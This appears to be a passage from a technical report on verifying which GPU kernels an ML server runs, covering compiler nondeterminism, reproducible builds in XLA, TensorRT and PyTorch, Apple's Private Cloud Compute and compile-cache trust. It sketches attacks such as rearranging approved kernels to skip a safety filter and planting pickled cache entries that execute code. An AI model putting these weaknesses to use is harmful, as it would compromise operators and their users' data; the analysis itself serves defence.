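A new compiler version can divide the model into kernels differently. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* warns that saved tuning results may become obsolete because a newer XLA generates different fusions. The old and new builds may then have different numbers of kernels, with no one-to-one match, so the verifier's whole allowlist needs replacing even though the model has not changed.

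Library updates can change which kernel runs without changing anything the compiler generated. Yang and colleagues found an example while working out how cuBLAS adds numbers. They multiplied matrices filled with ones, so each entry of the result should equal the number of terms in its sum. On a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, with sums of 8,648 terms, cuBLAS 13.1.1 lost eight terms because it divided the work among nine groups of threads and dropped the remainder. Version 12.8.5 did not divide the sum and got the right answer. With 57,608 terms, version 13.1.1 was correct and version 12.8.5 lost eight.

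PyTorch's ordinary matrix product never runs the faulty code, so few users will have noticed. But the example shows that a library update can change which kernel runs, and even the result, without changing the hash of the graph or of any generated kernel. A container hash will change with the update if the container includes the library.

If the driver translates PTX at launch, it may reorder additions, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a driver update can also change the last bits of a result without changing the PTX hash. The verifier can at least tell from the driver version in the attestation token that the translator may have changed.

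Version changes usually affect many kernels at once and coincide with a new container hash or driver version. If a hash changes but no version does, the verifier should first suspect timing, shape or tampering.

### Bytes that do not affect the computation

Some differences have nothing to do with the instructions. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a developer compiled a file that defined a single constant. Two runs of NVIDIA's compiler gave two different SHA-256 hashes. The compiler had built an internal name for the constant and ended it with a number that changed each time:

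```
_ZN44_GLOBAL__N__432e6cba_6_foo_cu_a222da5b_37308L10MyVariableE
_ZN44_GLOBAL__N__432e6cba_6_foo_cu_a222da5b_37378L10MyVariableE
```

The only difference is between the numbers 37308 and 37378, which may be process numbers, though nobody in the thread confirms it. The build became repeatable when the developer removed the anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that makes a name private to one file. Random file paths also ended up in the binary unless a particular compiler option was set. TorchInductor's kernel source has a similar problem because it includes a comment that names a user's folder.

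The order in which kernels are written could also change the hash. In a hypothetical case, a compiler builds kernels in parallel and writes each to a package as it finishes, so the package hash could change even though every kernel inside stays the same. This may be less of a concern for TensorRT, since the reply to orong13 says that saving one engine repeatedly should not produce different files.

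The verifier can ignore incidental differences by extracting each kernel and comparing only the instructions. Hashing only the type and position of each instruction would leave out names and paths, but it would also miss a changed constant or register, so a verifier checking for tampering should include the operands. Removing only the parts known to be harmless, such as comments and symbol names, and hashing everything else is safer.

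### How often rebuilds differ

Nobody appears to have published how often repeated builds of one model give different kernel hashes. The closest measurement comes from *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The study reran the model with the same settings in a new process on a new virtual machine. On both an A100 and an H100, every output file differed from the first run in all 50 predictions, although the top-ranked structure never changed. On the smaller L4 GPU, with Triton kernels, the top-ranked structure changed in 7.7% of predictions (interval 4.7% to 11.0%).

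Those figures count changed outputs, so they can't show how many binaries changed. An unchanged program can also give different outputs on different runs.

For PyTorch's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*, a developer isolated the effect of autotuning by running three models, then running them again with deliberately distorted timings so that the autotuner would make different choices. The numerical results changed for BERT and GoogLeNet but not for DistilGPT2. Kernel choice can therefore affect the results, but the experiment did not measure how often ordinary noise changes the choice.

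A verifier can measure how often its own model produces different kernel hashes by building it repeatedly and recording every hash. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 20 independent builds all give the same hash for a kernel, the rate of other hashes could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 300 matching builds, the limit falls to about 1%. The builds should run on separate machines under different loads, since 300 builds on one quiet server would all run under the same conditions.

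### When one binary gives different results

Hashing identifies code, and identical code can still produce different numbers. The cause is the order of addition. Computers store a floating-point number with limited precision, so a tiny number can vanish when added to a large one. Yang and colleagues used this to probe cuBLAS with the values 1,024, −1,024 and 2⁻¹⁵. In 32-bit arithmetic the order changes the answer:

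```
(2^-15 + 1024) - 1024  =  0
2^-15 + (1024 - 1024)  =  2^-15
```

Some GPU operations fix this order only while they run. In a scatter operation, for instance, many threads add values to the same place in memory. According to OpenXLA, the order depends on how the hardware schedules the threads, so results can vary between runs of the same executable. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that a small graph neural network was trained 1,000 times and no two runs ended with the same weights. The deterministic version took 0.48 seconds to train instead of 0.18, which helps explain why people accept the variation.

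Server load causes similar differences in language models by changing the batch size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names batch size as the most common source of numerical noise, because it changes how kernels carry out the computation. A different batch size may lead the software to run a different kernel, which a record of kernel hashes could show. It may also change the order of addition inside an approved kernel, which leaves the hash unchanged.

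Compile-time and run-time variation therefore need separate treatment. Fixing the autotuner's choices gives the verifier a stable binary but does not make a scatter operation repeatable, and removing the scatter operation does not stop the autotuner from choosing a different kernel next time. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* has separate settings for autotuning and for atomic additions, which let several threads safely update one memory location. A reply to daniel.widmann in *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* says that one engine should give the same output for the same input but that building it is not deterministic.

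Kernels with different hashes can also give identical results. Yang and colleagues compiled 6,304 configurations of one matrix multiplication kernel, and all returned the same bytes on the test inputs. For flash attention, 2,720 configurations produced 266 distinct sets of output. An allowlist of binary hashes could therefore contain thousands of entries for kernels that do the same thing. Testing alone doesn't show that the kernels agree on every input, so the verifier can't merge the entries without further evidence.

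### Counting programs and counting kernels

Even modest variation makes a hash of the whole program hard to use. Suppose a model has two tuned kernels, and the autotuner may choose either of two versions of each. There are four possible programs (2 × 2) and four possible kernels (2 + 2). With three such kernels there are eight programs but only six kernels. In general, if each of *n* kernels has *c* near-tied candidates and the choices are independent, there are

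- *cⁿ* possible hashes of the whole program, and
- *c* × *n* possible hashes of individual kernels.

For 30 kernels with three candidates each, 3³⁰ is about 2.06 × 10¹⁴, against 90 kernel hashes. Stored as 32-byte hashes, the list of programs would take up roughly 6.6 petabytes and the list of kernels less than 3 kilobytes. These values of *n* and *c* are illustrative, since nobody seems to have counted near-ties in a real model. The table shows how sensitive the totals are to *c*:

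| Near-tied candidates per kernel | Whole-program hashes (30 kernels) | Kernel hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | about 1.07 × 10⁹ | 60 |
| 3 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ | 90 |
| 5 | about 9.31 × 10²⁰ | 150 |

*n* counts the distinct kernels that the autotuner tunes, which may be far fewer than the operations in the model. XLA can save one tuning result per distinct fusion, so 40 identical layers may share one choice. Supporting more GPU types and input shapes raises the total. With three GPU types and ten groups of input shapes, each needing its own kernels, the 90 entries become 2,700. Software can still handle that many, but nobody would review them by hand.

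Even if each of the 30 kernels independently differed from its usual version in only 1% of builds, about 26% of builds would contain at least one unusual kernel. A verifier relying on the usual program hash would reject roughly a quarter of honest builds, whereas one checking kernels individually would have only a few entries to investigate.

The shorter list does not record which kernel belongs where. A program could launch approved kernels in the wrong order, repeat one and skip another, or combine kernels from two models on the list, and every hash would still match. If any of the 90 kernels may appear in any of the 30 places, about 4 × 10⁵⁸ arrangements would pass the check, compared with the 2.06 × 10¹⁴ that the compiler could produce. Most of the extra arrangements would crash or produce nonsense, but an attacker needs only one that works, such as one that leaves out a safety filter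 at the end of the model.

The verifier can recover this information without a longer list by tying each launch site to the kernels allowed there, as Lindenmeier and colleagues do in WarpGuard. It also needs trustworthy evidence of where the program launched each kernel, because a kernel's hash does not show where it was launched.

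## Holding the compiler's output fixed

A verifier has fewer hashes to approve if the compiler's choices don't vary between machines. The operator can tune or compile the model once on a build machine and have every server reuse the result. In confidential mode, this also avoids relying on the protected machine's restricted timers, which can mislead an autotuner.

Vendors offer settings for keeping compiler output fixed under names such as "deterministic" and "reproducible", but those words can refer to different guarantees. One is that the compiler chooses the same kernel variants and tuning parameters in every build. Another is that the program returns bit-identical results whenever it receives the same input. The strictest is that separate builds produce identical bytes. An allowlist of hashes requires this last guarantee, because the other two still allow the bytes to differ. For example,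 a random number in an internal name changes a file's hash without affecting the compiler's choices or the program's results.

If the operator builds a file once and copies it to every server, every copy has the same hash, even if the compiler's output varies between builds. Separate builds need to produce identical bytes only when each server compiles for itself or when someone wants to check the operator's build by repeating it.

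### XLA: reusing saved tuning results

XLA can save the results of autotuning to a file and read them back in later compilations. An operator would proceed as follows:

1. Compile the model on the type of GPU that will serve it, for every input shape it will accept, with `--xla_gpu_dump_autotune_results_to` set to a file name.
2. Put that file in the container image, so that the container's hash covers it.
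3. Compile on the servers with `--xla_gpu_load_autotune_results_from` set to the same file, and switch on `--xla_gpu_require_complete_aot_autotune_results`.

The file holds one record for each fusion. OpenXLA prints an example, which looks like this with the notation simplified:

```
device:  CUDA 8.0, 108 cores, 1.41 GHz, 1555 GB/s memory, 40 MB L2 cache
hlo:     multiply a 16 × 51 matrix by a 51 × 16 matrix
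time:    31744 nanoseconds
triton:  tile size 32 × 32 × 32, split 1, stages 1, warps 4
```

The last entry holds the six settings that Triton needs to generate the kernel. XLA writes the file as readable text if its name ends in `.txt` or `.textproto`, so a reviewer can compare two versions line by line.

The device entry describes a card with compute capability 8.0 and a memory bandwidth of 1,555 GB/s. OpenXLA's description file for an 80 GB A100 lists the same compute capability but a bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s. OpenXLA does not explain how closely a record must match the GPU, so one set of results may not work on both kinds of A100. An operator who has both should test this.

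The third flag is the important one for a verifier. Without it, XLA reuses the records it finds and autotunes everything else, so a single missing record brings back the timing noise without warning. With the flag on, according to OpenXLA, a missing record stops compilation with a `NotFound` error. A successful compilation therefore guarantees that no live timing took place. The operator risks an outage, however, because JAX recompiles a function when it meets a new input shape, and a shape that nobody tuned in advance would fail instead of running a little slower. A new GPU type or XLA version can also leave the file incomplete.

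OpenXLA also supports a directory of tuning results, to which XLA adds an entry whenever it encounters a new fusion. This suits a developer who works on several models, but not a verifier, because the directory's contents change on the server. XLA does not check whether the entries came from the same compiler version, so users have to keep a separate directory for each version.

A simpler option is `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, which switches the timing off. XLA then uses a default or the first valid configuration, so there is no tuning file to ship or protect. OpenXLA warns that these kernels will be slower than tuned ones but gives no figures. XLA's defaults should do better than the mismatched settings that Ringlein and colleagues tried, though nobody seems to have published a comparison.

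Some operations, such as scatter, can give different results between runs even with a fixed binary. XLA's `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` flag discards kernels whose results can vary between runs, rewrites some operations as a series of deterministic ones, and turns off live autotuning. OpenXLA lists the drawbacks without measuring them: scatter operations need extra sorting, XLA stops considering some fast kernel generators, and compilation fails if the model contains an operation with no deterministic version.

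OpenXLA therefore promises the same choices with the tuning settings and the same numerical results with the last flag, but not the same bytes. Two compilations from the same HLO, compiler version and tuning file would probably produce very similar PTX, though this is an inference that no published test confirms.

### TensorRT: fixing the tactics or shipping the engine

TensorRT's editable timing cache lets a developer repeat an earlier build's decisions. The developer sets the flag `kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE` during the first build and keeps the cache file and the log. According to NVIDIA, the log lists each layer's name and key, the available tactics and the one TensorRT selected. Before a later build, the developer updates the cache to assign a tactic to each layer and passes it to the builder, which then has only one option for each layer. If the developer assigns tactics to only some layers,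 the builder presumably still chooses the rest.

NVIDIA describes TensorRT's timing cache under the heading "Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds". NVIDIA uses "reproducible" more narrowly than most software projects, where it means that anyone can repeat the build and get an identical file. The cache recreates the choice of algorithms, but NVIDIA doesn't say whether the finished engine will be byte-for-byte identical.

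A developer can check whether the compiler made the same choices in two builds even if their hashes differ. TensorRT's engine inspector prints the contents of an engine layer by layer, including the name of each tactic. One tactic name in an example from NVIDIA begins with `sm80_xmma_fprop_implicit_gemm` and also specifies number formats and tile sizes. The developer must request detailed output when building the engine, since the default records only the layers' names. The inspector also omits the details of some subgraphs that TensorRT's newer optimiser handles.

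Shipping one engine is easier than rebuilding it, and most operators already build their engines before deployment. TensorRT refuses to load an engine built with a different TensorRT version, down to the patch and build numbers, or for a GPU with a different compute capability. It only warns about other mismatches, such as a different number of multiprocessors or a smaller L2 cache. These checks don't protect against an altered file, so the verifier still needs the hash.

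One engine can run on several GPU models because some mismatches only cause a warning. NVIDIA suggests using an engine built on an RTX 4080 for the RTX 4090 as well, and expects only a small loss of speed in most cases.

Compatibility modes stretch one engine further:

- **Same compute capability.** The engine works on every GPU with the compute capability of the build machine. It may be slower than an unrestricted engine.
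- **Ampere and later.** The engine works on NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) onwards. TensorRT excludes tactics that use instructions specific to one architecture or that need more shared memory than some cards have. NVIDIA expects this mode to be slower than the first, and says that the loss depends on the model and the input sizes.
- **Later TensorRT versions.** An engine built with TensorRT 8.6 or newer can run on later versions, so one built with version 8 works with versions 9 and 10. It may also be slower.

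NVIDIA gives no percentages for any of these modes, so an operator has to measure the loss on its own model.

In the last mode, TensorRT by default puts a copy of a small runtime library inside the engine, so the engine's hash covers that library too. The application must then explicitly allow the engine to run code on the CPU. Leaving the library out saves about 40 MiB per engine, but the verifier must then measure the library separately.

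An operator who often retrains a model can keep the compiled code fixed by using an engine with replaceable or stripped weights. However, some optimisations need the weights in advance and may be lost. In NVIDIA's example, TensorRT normally combines a convolution and the GELU activation that follows it into a single kernel, with GELU's constants written in. If the constants are replaceable, it may need separate kernels. A developer can keep more of these optimisations by marking only the weights that training will change as replaceable.

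### PyTorch: compiling before launch

AOTInductor compiles PyTorch models on a build machine, and the operator ships the resulting package. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) gives the example of a small network whose inputs have ten numbers each. The developer declares that the batch size may vary between 1 and 1,024, compiles the network with a batch of 8, and then runs the same package on batches of 8 and 1. The `max_autotune` option makes PyTorch search more thoroughly for fast kernels during the build.

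The package fixes the generated kernels, the C++ code that launches them and the range of shapes they accept, so a prompt of unusual length cannot trigger a new compilation. But it does not fix everything that runs on the GPU. If PyTorch sends a matrix product to cuBLAS, that library presumably still chooses its own kernel on the server, so the operator must also keep the library version constant.

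PyTorch requires the input to a compiled model to have the same size, number format and memory layout as the example input, apart from dimensions that the developer declared variable. It checks this only if the operator sets `AOTI_RUNTIME_CHECK_INPUTS` to 1, and leaving the check off might let an input reach kernels that were compiled for a different shape. PyTorch's instructions also suggest that developers who train on one platform and serve on another can save the exported graph and compile it on the serving platform, but that would put the compiler back on the machine the verifier is trying to check. A separate build machine with the same type of GPU is a better choice.

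Developers who want to stay in Python can use `aot_compile()`, a newer option that is still experimental. According to PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile*, it traces the model, generates code, compiles kernels and autotunes in advance, then saves the result to a file. It is stricter than ordinary torch.compile. A graph break causes a build error, and an input with an unexpected shape fails a guard instead of starting a new compilation. A developer can switch the guards off, so a verifier who relies on them also needs to check the Python code.

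PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* shows how to save, in one package, a model that runs partly on TensorRT kernels and partly on PyTorch kernels, although this works only on Linux.

If the server has to compile for itself, PyTorch offers a weaker guarantee. In version 2.10, PyTorch (2026) made torch.compile obey the existing deterministic mode, enabled by `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. Two compilations should then "perform the same operations exactly". This covers the compiler's choices and probably the numerical results, but not the bytes of a `.cubin` file. Drisspg's FlexAttention tests are similarly limited, because the checksums that matched after the fix were of the gradients, not the binaries.

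PyTorch reports the overhead of determinism for only one function, which builds FlexAttention's block masks. These masks record which parts of a sequence may attend to each other. In version 2.13, the deterministic method added 0.2% overhead for a sequence of 32,768 tokens and generally well under 1% at longer lengths. These measurements are of little use for estimating the slowdown of a whole model, which depends on which operations need a slower version.

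AMD's guide to TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models, goes further. For strict determinism, it recommends a setting that disables torch.compile altogether. This might also appeal to a verifier, because the GPU then runs kernels that came with PyTorch and the vendor's libraries, and a hash of the container covers those files. The operator loses whatever speed the compiler provided, which is presumably why few would do this on a busy server.

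### Does anybody promise the same bytes?

None of the three vendors promises byte-identical compiler output in its documentation on determinism, and no published test seems to have checked for it. NVIDIA does guarantee that, by default, the summing routine in CUB, a library of building blocks for GPU programs, returns identical results for the same input, launch configuration and GPU. That guarantee covers the numerical results, not the compiled code.

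Compilers for ordinary programs can meet a higher standard. The Go compiler has a test that builds one source file several ways and fails with the message "concurrent and serial builds produced different output" if any two of the resulting files differ by even one byte. This test would catch the fault in the previous section's hypothetical compiler, which writes kernels to a file in the order it finishes them.

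An operator could run a similar test on GPU code by compiling the model twice on separate machines, loading the same tuning results both times, and comparing the kernels one by one. Since timing could no longer affect the outcome, any remaining difference would probably come from names, file paths or the order in which output was written. The comparison should use the files inside a PyTorch package, not the package itself, because a zip archive stores a date and time for each entry and can change even when its contents do not.

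Matching PTX does not guarantee matching machine code, because the driver may still have to translate the PTX. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that this translation lets software run on GPUs released after it was built. Nobody could have allowlisted the resulting binary in advance. To keep the machine code fixed, the operator has to ship a `.cubin` file for every type of GPU. If any PTX remains, the verifier also needs to keep the driver version constant.

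### What a fleet adds up to

The number of allowlist entries grows quickly once an operator runs more than one kind of server. Suppose a company has 4 types of GPU and keeps 3 software releases in service while it upgrades its machines. It compiles its model for 6 ranges of input length, and each build contains 200 kernels. If every combination produces different binaries, the allowlist has 4 × 3 × 6 × 200 = 14,400 hashes. None of these figures is unusual.

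The list takes up only about 460 kilobytes, so it is easy to store and search, but producing it is more work. The 14,400 hashes come from 72 builds, and each new PyTorch release requires 24 more builds across four types of GPU. PyTorch planned a new version every two months in 2026. If the company adopts each one and retires its oldest, it replaces 4,800 hashes, a third of the list, every two months. A fifth type of GPU would add another 3,600, and new types keep arriving. PyTorch 2.14 can already generate kernels for Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell.

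The calculation assumes that the compiler's choices are fixed. Without that assumption, if 30 of the 200 kernels each had three near-tied candidates, the list would grow by only 30%, to 18,720 entries. The main benefit of fixing the choices is that the verifier can hash whole builds again. Each build then has one possible form instead of about 2 × 10¹⁴, so 72 hashes cover the fleet.

The company can reduce the total further, usually by accepting some loss of speed:

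| Arrangement | Calculation | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Every kernel separately | 4 × 3 × 6 × 200 | 14,400 |
| Every kernel, if one build accepts all six input ranges | 4 × 3 × 200 | 2,400 |
| One hash per build | 4 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| One hash per build, if one build accepts all six input ranges | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| TensorRT engines that later versions can load | 4 GPU types | 4 |
| TensorRT engines for Ampere and later GPUs | 3 releases | 3 |

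The two TensorRT rows assume that each engine covers all six input ranges, which TensorRT's variable shapes allow. The version-compatible row also assumes that the company builds its engines with the oldest of its three releases, because an engine cannot run on a version older than the one that built it.

Code outside TensorRT may also need fewer builds. Some GPU features work on only one compute capability, but the "family-specific" features that NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell also work on later GPUs with the same major version number. One build of a kernel that uses only family-specific features could run on several cards, if the compiler can target the family.

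Some vendors are instead moving the last step of compilation to the user's machine. In July 2026, *SPIR-V on ROCm* (Yang, Voicu et al., 2026) announced that AMD's GPU software would support shipping a program in one portable form and finishing the compilation where it runs. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has compiled code in advance for each type of GPU since its first release. The paper compares the change to the one that CPU software made in the 1990s, when the combinations of hardware, workload and deployment became too numerous to list at build time. For a verifier, this change would replace a long list of known binaries with a short list of portable programs whose machine code does not exist until they reach a server.

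### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the best-known service that promises to publish all its software, handles requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone or Mac. Apple originally built it entirely on its own chips, with rules that prevent a compiler from running on the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a "trust cache", a list of approved code that Apple signs for each server. The Secure Enclave, the security processor on Apple's chips, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server is running. Apple says this also prevents "compilation or injection of new code at runtime".

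Apple publishes the measurements of all code that runs on PCC in a log that nobody can alter without detection. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also releases the software images within 90 days of their entry in the log so that researchers can inspect them. Researchers can confirm which binaries run, but because Apple publishes only part of the source code, they have to examine machine code to work out much of what those binaries do.

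In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. This matters for allowlisting because NVIDIA's software stack commonly compiles kernels at run time, unlike the software on Apple's original servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats that "all binaries will be published for public inspection" and that Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. The transparency rules cover everything from the firmware to the application code.

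The announcement does not mention GPU kernels, runtime compilation or compile caches, and it does not repeat the earlier statement that servers cannot compile new code. Apple's partners give no more detail. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack that Google and Apple developed together, but any compilation of the model would take place inside the confidential virtual machine, and the host runs outside it. NVIDIA's announcement covers attestation only in general terms.

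If servers compiled their own kernels, Apple would find it hard to keep its promise to publish every binary, unless it could predict the kernels' exact bytes. The simplest way to keep the promise would be to ship finished kernels inside the published images. It is only a guess that Apple does this, but its restart policy makes the guess more plausible. Apple restarts its shared inference software after a short time to limit what an attacker could gain, and compiling or tuning kernels after every restart would be slow. The update to the PCC security guide that Apple has promised for later in 2026 could state how the NVIDIA servers obtain their kernels.

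## Deciding whether to trust a compile cache

Operators who do not ship finished kernels can keep a compile cache to avoid recompiling them after every restart. When a server needs a kernel, the compiler first checks the cache for one already compiled from the same inputs. If it finds one (a hit), it loads the stored code; otherwise (a miss), it compiles the kernel and usually saves the result. Two servers with identical containers can run different binaries, because one may load a kernel that another machine compiled last month while the other compiles its own and gets different timings.

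This can also happen within one cluster. According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, every process compiles the program on the first run, but only the rank 0 process writes to the cache. On the next run, all processes try to read what rank 0 wrote. If they tuned their kernels separately the first time, some GPUs will switch to a different kernel after a restart even though nobody changed the software.

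Operators accept this because compiling is slow. In *Keep Warm with Portable torch.compile Caches*, Fan (2025) timed the first run of ResNet152 at 21.1 seconds with an empty cache and 8.9 seconds with a full one. Large language models take longer. In an undated forum thread, *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile*, a user reported waiting more than 15 minutes on every run for Llama 3 70B. An undated AWS source puts the delay at up to several minutes and says the compiled files for a 60 GB model take up only about 15 MB. The language model server vLLM uses a cache by default, and SGLang recommends building the cache once and copying the folder to other machines.

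SGLang runs torch.compile in an autotuning mode, so two SGLang servers that start with empty caches may end up with different kernels. AWS describes compile cache files as "deterministic for a given configuration", which is too strong for servers that autotune.

### What a matching key shows

A cache key is a hash of a compilation's inputs. In simplified form:

```
key   = hash(graph, input shapes, settings, compiler version, GPU)
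entry = the output of an earlier compilation, stored under that key
```

To look up a kernel, the server hashes its own inputs and fetches whatever is stored under the resulting key. A match shows that the server requested the right entry, but not that the stored kernel came from those inputs, because the key is calculated without the kernel. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore replace the kernel and keep the same key.

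An allowlist needs hashes of the compiled output, because a list of approved cache keys would accept any kernel that somebody had stored under an approved key. An output hash identifies the stored bytes exactly but doesn't reveal which inputs produced them.

Even a cache that nobody has tampered with can return the wrong kernel if its key leaves out something that affects compilation. JAX's key covers the unoptimised HLO, the version of JAX's compiled library, the relevant XLA flags, and the number, arrangement and name of the GPUs. It doesn't include the driver version, so after a driver update JAX will keep using kernels that XLA tuned under the old driver. PyTorch lets developers add their own optimisation passes and identifies each pass in the key by an ID that the developer supplies. A developer who edits a pass but keeps its ID would get the old kernels back.

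AMD's FlyDSL tool for writing GPU kernels can save tuning results to a file, which deliberately does not identify the compiler or the kernel's source, as AMD's *Offline autotune configs* explains. AMD tells developers to review these files before deployment and to retune when the compiler or the source changes. Review may not be enough, because FlyDSL checks a scratch cache of earlier results on the same machine before it checks the reviewed file.

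### PyTorch's separate caches

PyTorch has several caches, and Ulgen, in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, lists what each one stores:

- **FXGraphCache:** compiled graphs.
- **TritonCache:** Triton's output, including `.cubin` files.
- **InductorCache:** the compiled graphs and the Triton output in one bundle.
- **AOTAutogradCache:** graphs that PyTorch prepares at an earlier stage, where it works out gradients.
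- **PGO cache:** decisions about which input dimensions may vary.
- **AutotuningCache:** the results of timing kernels.

All of them share one directory, by default `/tmp/torchinductor_` followed by the user's name.

The tuning results are probably the least dangerous part of the cache. An older release of PyTorch stores them as plain JSON text. Somebody who edits the timings can make the compiler choose a slower kernel or one that rounds differently, but the approved compiler still generates that kernel.

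A compiled graph carries more risk because PyTorch runs the code it contains. The source code of PyTorch 2.6 shows how a lookup works:

1. PyTorch calculates the key and opens the folder with that name.
2. It loads the files in the folder one at a time, in alphabetical order.
3. It checks the guards stored in each file and uses the first entry whose guards pass. An entry without guards passes automatically.

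PyTorch names each file after the SHA-256 hash of its contents, which a verifier could check. But the lookup never recalculates the hash, so an altered file loads normally. An attacker could add a file with no guards and a name that sorts first, and PyTorch would use it instead of the genuine entry.

Loading cache files can itself be dangerous because they are in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. Pickle can execute code while it loads an object, as Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* explains. A malicious entry could therefore run Python code on the CPU before PyTorch checks its guards.

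If the hospital with a confidential virtual machine kept its compile cache on the cloud provider's storage, the provider could plant an entry that runs inside the machine and reads the decrypted patient notes. The attestation report would still match, because the entry enters the machine after the measurements are taken.

PyTorch can also share compiled graphs and tuning results through a Redis server. *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, by Ulgen and Larsen, lists a host and a port as the connection settings, but no signing key. When PyTorch finds an entry on the server, it saves a copy on the local disk and uses that copy on later runs, so a bad entry can remain after the operator disconnects the server.

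### Mega-Cache

Mega-Cache is PyTorch's portable bundle of compile cache contents. After running a compiled model, a developer calls `save_cache_artifacts`, which returns a single block of bytes to store in a file or database. Passing those bytes to `load_cache_artifacts` on another machine fills its caches with compiled graphs, Triton binaries and tuning results.

According to Ulgen, PyTorch reuses cached files only with the same PyTorch version, Triton version and GPU. For compiled graphs, the cache key includes a hash of PyTorch's source files, the Triton and CUDA versions and the name of the GPU, so a server with a different version or GPU calculates a different key and finds no cached file. This protects against accidental mismatches, but not against an attacker, who can run the same software and calculate the same key.

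In PyTorch's source code, each record in the bundle consists of a type, a key and the stored bytes. The loader writes each record into the local cache under the key that came with it, without checking a signature or comparing the bytes with an expected hash. The current function, documented in PyTorch's *torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts*, accepts only the block of bytes, so a caller cannot supply a signature for it to check.

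Unpacking the bundle does not use pickle, but the compiled graphs inside are pickled, and PyTorch unpickles them when the model first needs them. An operator must therefore check the bundle before unpacking it.

A bundle from the wrong PyTorch version may also appear to load correctly. PyTorch writes the records to disk and returns a list of their keys, but never uses the compiled graphs. The first request is then slow, and the verifier finds kernels that nobody approved.

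### JAX and XLA

JAX's compilation cache stays off until the developer chooses a directory for it. In an older version of JAX, each entry is a compressed file containing the compilation time in four bytes, followed by the XLA executable. To load it, JAX finds the file by its key, decompresses it and passes the executable to XLA. The file contains no signature or hash of the output.

The JAX developers warn that the function for loading a saved executable may run arbitrary code, and that it will probably never be safe with untrusted data. JAX's compile cache loads executables in much the same way, so the warning presumably applies to its entries too.

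Even with a populated cache, JAX compiles some programs again at every start, so a verifier should expect fresh kernels from them. By default, JAX saves only programs that take more than a second to compile. It never saves functions that call back into Python on the CPU. Functions with custom rules for dividing work among GPUs get a new key on every run, because their HLO contains a memory address that changes. Developers can lower the one-second limit, and for custom rules JAX recommends wrapping the operation in its `shard_map` function, which keeps the key stable.

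XLA also has a kernel cache, which is off by default, and a cache of tuning results for each fusion. Turning on JAX's compilation cache also turns on the tuning cache, so XLA can reuse old tuning results even when JAX has to recompile the program. An operator who clears only the compiled programs leaves the tuning results in place, even if they came from an older version of XLA.

JAX also lets developers add their own text to the cache key. Adding the driver version, for instance, would force a recompilation after each driver update. An attacker who knows the text can still calculate the key, so this helps avoid outdated entries but doesn't protect against tampering.

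### Torch-TensorRT

Torch-TensorRT saves engines only if the developer asks it to. By default, it stores them in `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache/`, with a limit of 5 GB. It divides the model into pieces and looks up each one separately. According to PyTorch, the cache key covers the structure of the piece, the shapes and number formats of its inputs, and the settings that affect the engine.

Because Torch-TensorRT zeroes the weights before hashing, a cache hit may load an engine built for a different fine-tuned version of the model. Torch-TensorRT then copies the current model's weights into that engine, though the stored file may still contain the other version's weights. From TensorRT 10.14, developers can save engines without weights, so a verifier can approve one engine and measure each set of weights separately.

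Each entry also contains a map from weight names to their locations in the engine. An attacker who altered the map might be able to leave some of the old weights in place. This is an inference from the file's contents, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The three-part key does not include the TensorRT version or the GPU model. TensorRT's own loading checks should catch the larger mismatches, but two GPU models with the same compute capability could share a cache, and one could then run an engine tuned for the other.

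PyTorch's description of the Torch-TensorRT engine cache doesn't mention signing cached engines. Torch-TensorRT compares the stored input shapes with the current ones, which can catch a mismatch but not an altered engine, so NVIDIA's warning about loading untrusted engines also applies to cached engines.

The timing cache is a separate file, `timing_cache.bin` by default, in the same directory. It holds the results of timing kernels, and PyTorch describes it as always active. A new build can therefore depend on timings from an earlier one even when the engine cache is off. A PyTorch example that measures the benefit of saved engines deletes the timing cache before each run to avoid distorting the comparison.

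TensorRT-RTX saves the kernels it compiles during inference to `runtime_cache.bin`. A file lock prevents corruption when several processes share the file, but does not protect it against deliberate changes. TensorRT-RTX has no timing cache because it does not autotune.

The table summarises the position for each cache:

| Cache | Default location | Authenticates its contents? | Can loading run code? |
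|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch compiled graphs | `/tmp/torchinductor_<user>` | No, in version 2.6 | Yes, through pickle |
| PyTorch tuning results | `/tmp/torchinductor_<user>` | No, in an older version | Unlikely, since they are JSON |
| Mega-Cache bundle | Chosen by the developer | No | Yes, when PyTorch reads the graphs |
| JAX compiled programs | None until the developer sets one | No, in an older version | Presumably, given JAX's warning |
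| XLA tuning results | Set through JAX | No check documented | Unlikely, since they are settings |
| Torch-TensorRT engines | `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache/` | No check documented | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| TensorRT timing cache | `timing_cache.bin` in the engine directory | No check documented | Not documented |

### Starting without a cache

The simplest policy is to start every server with empty caches. The verifier then has no stored code to trust, which meets one of the conditions for approving only the compiler and its inputs.

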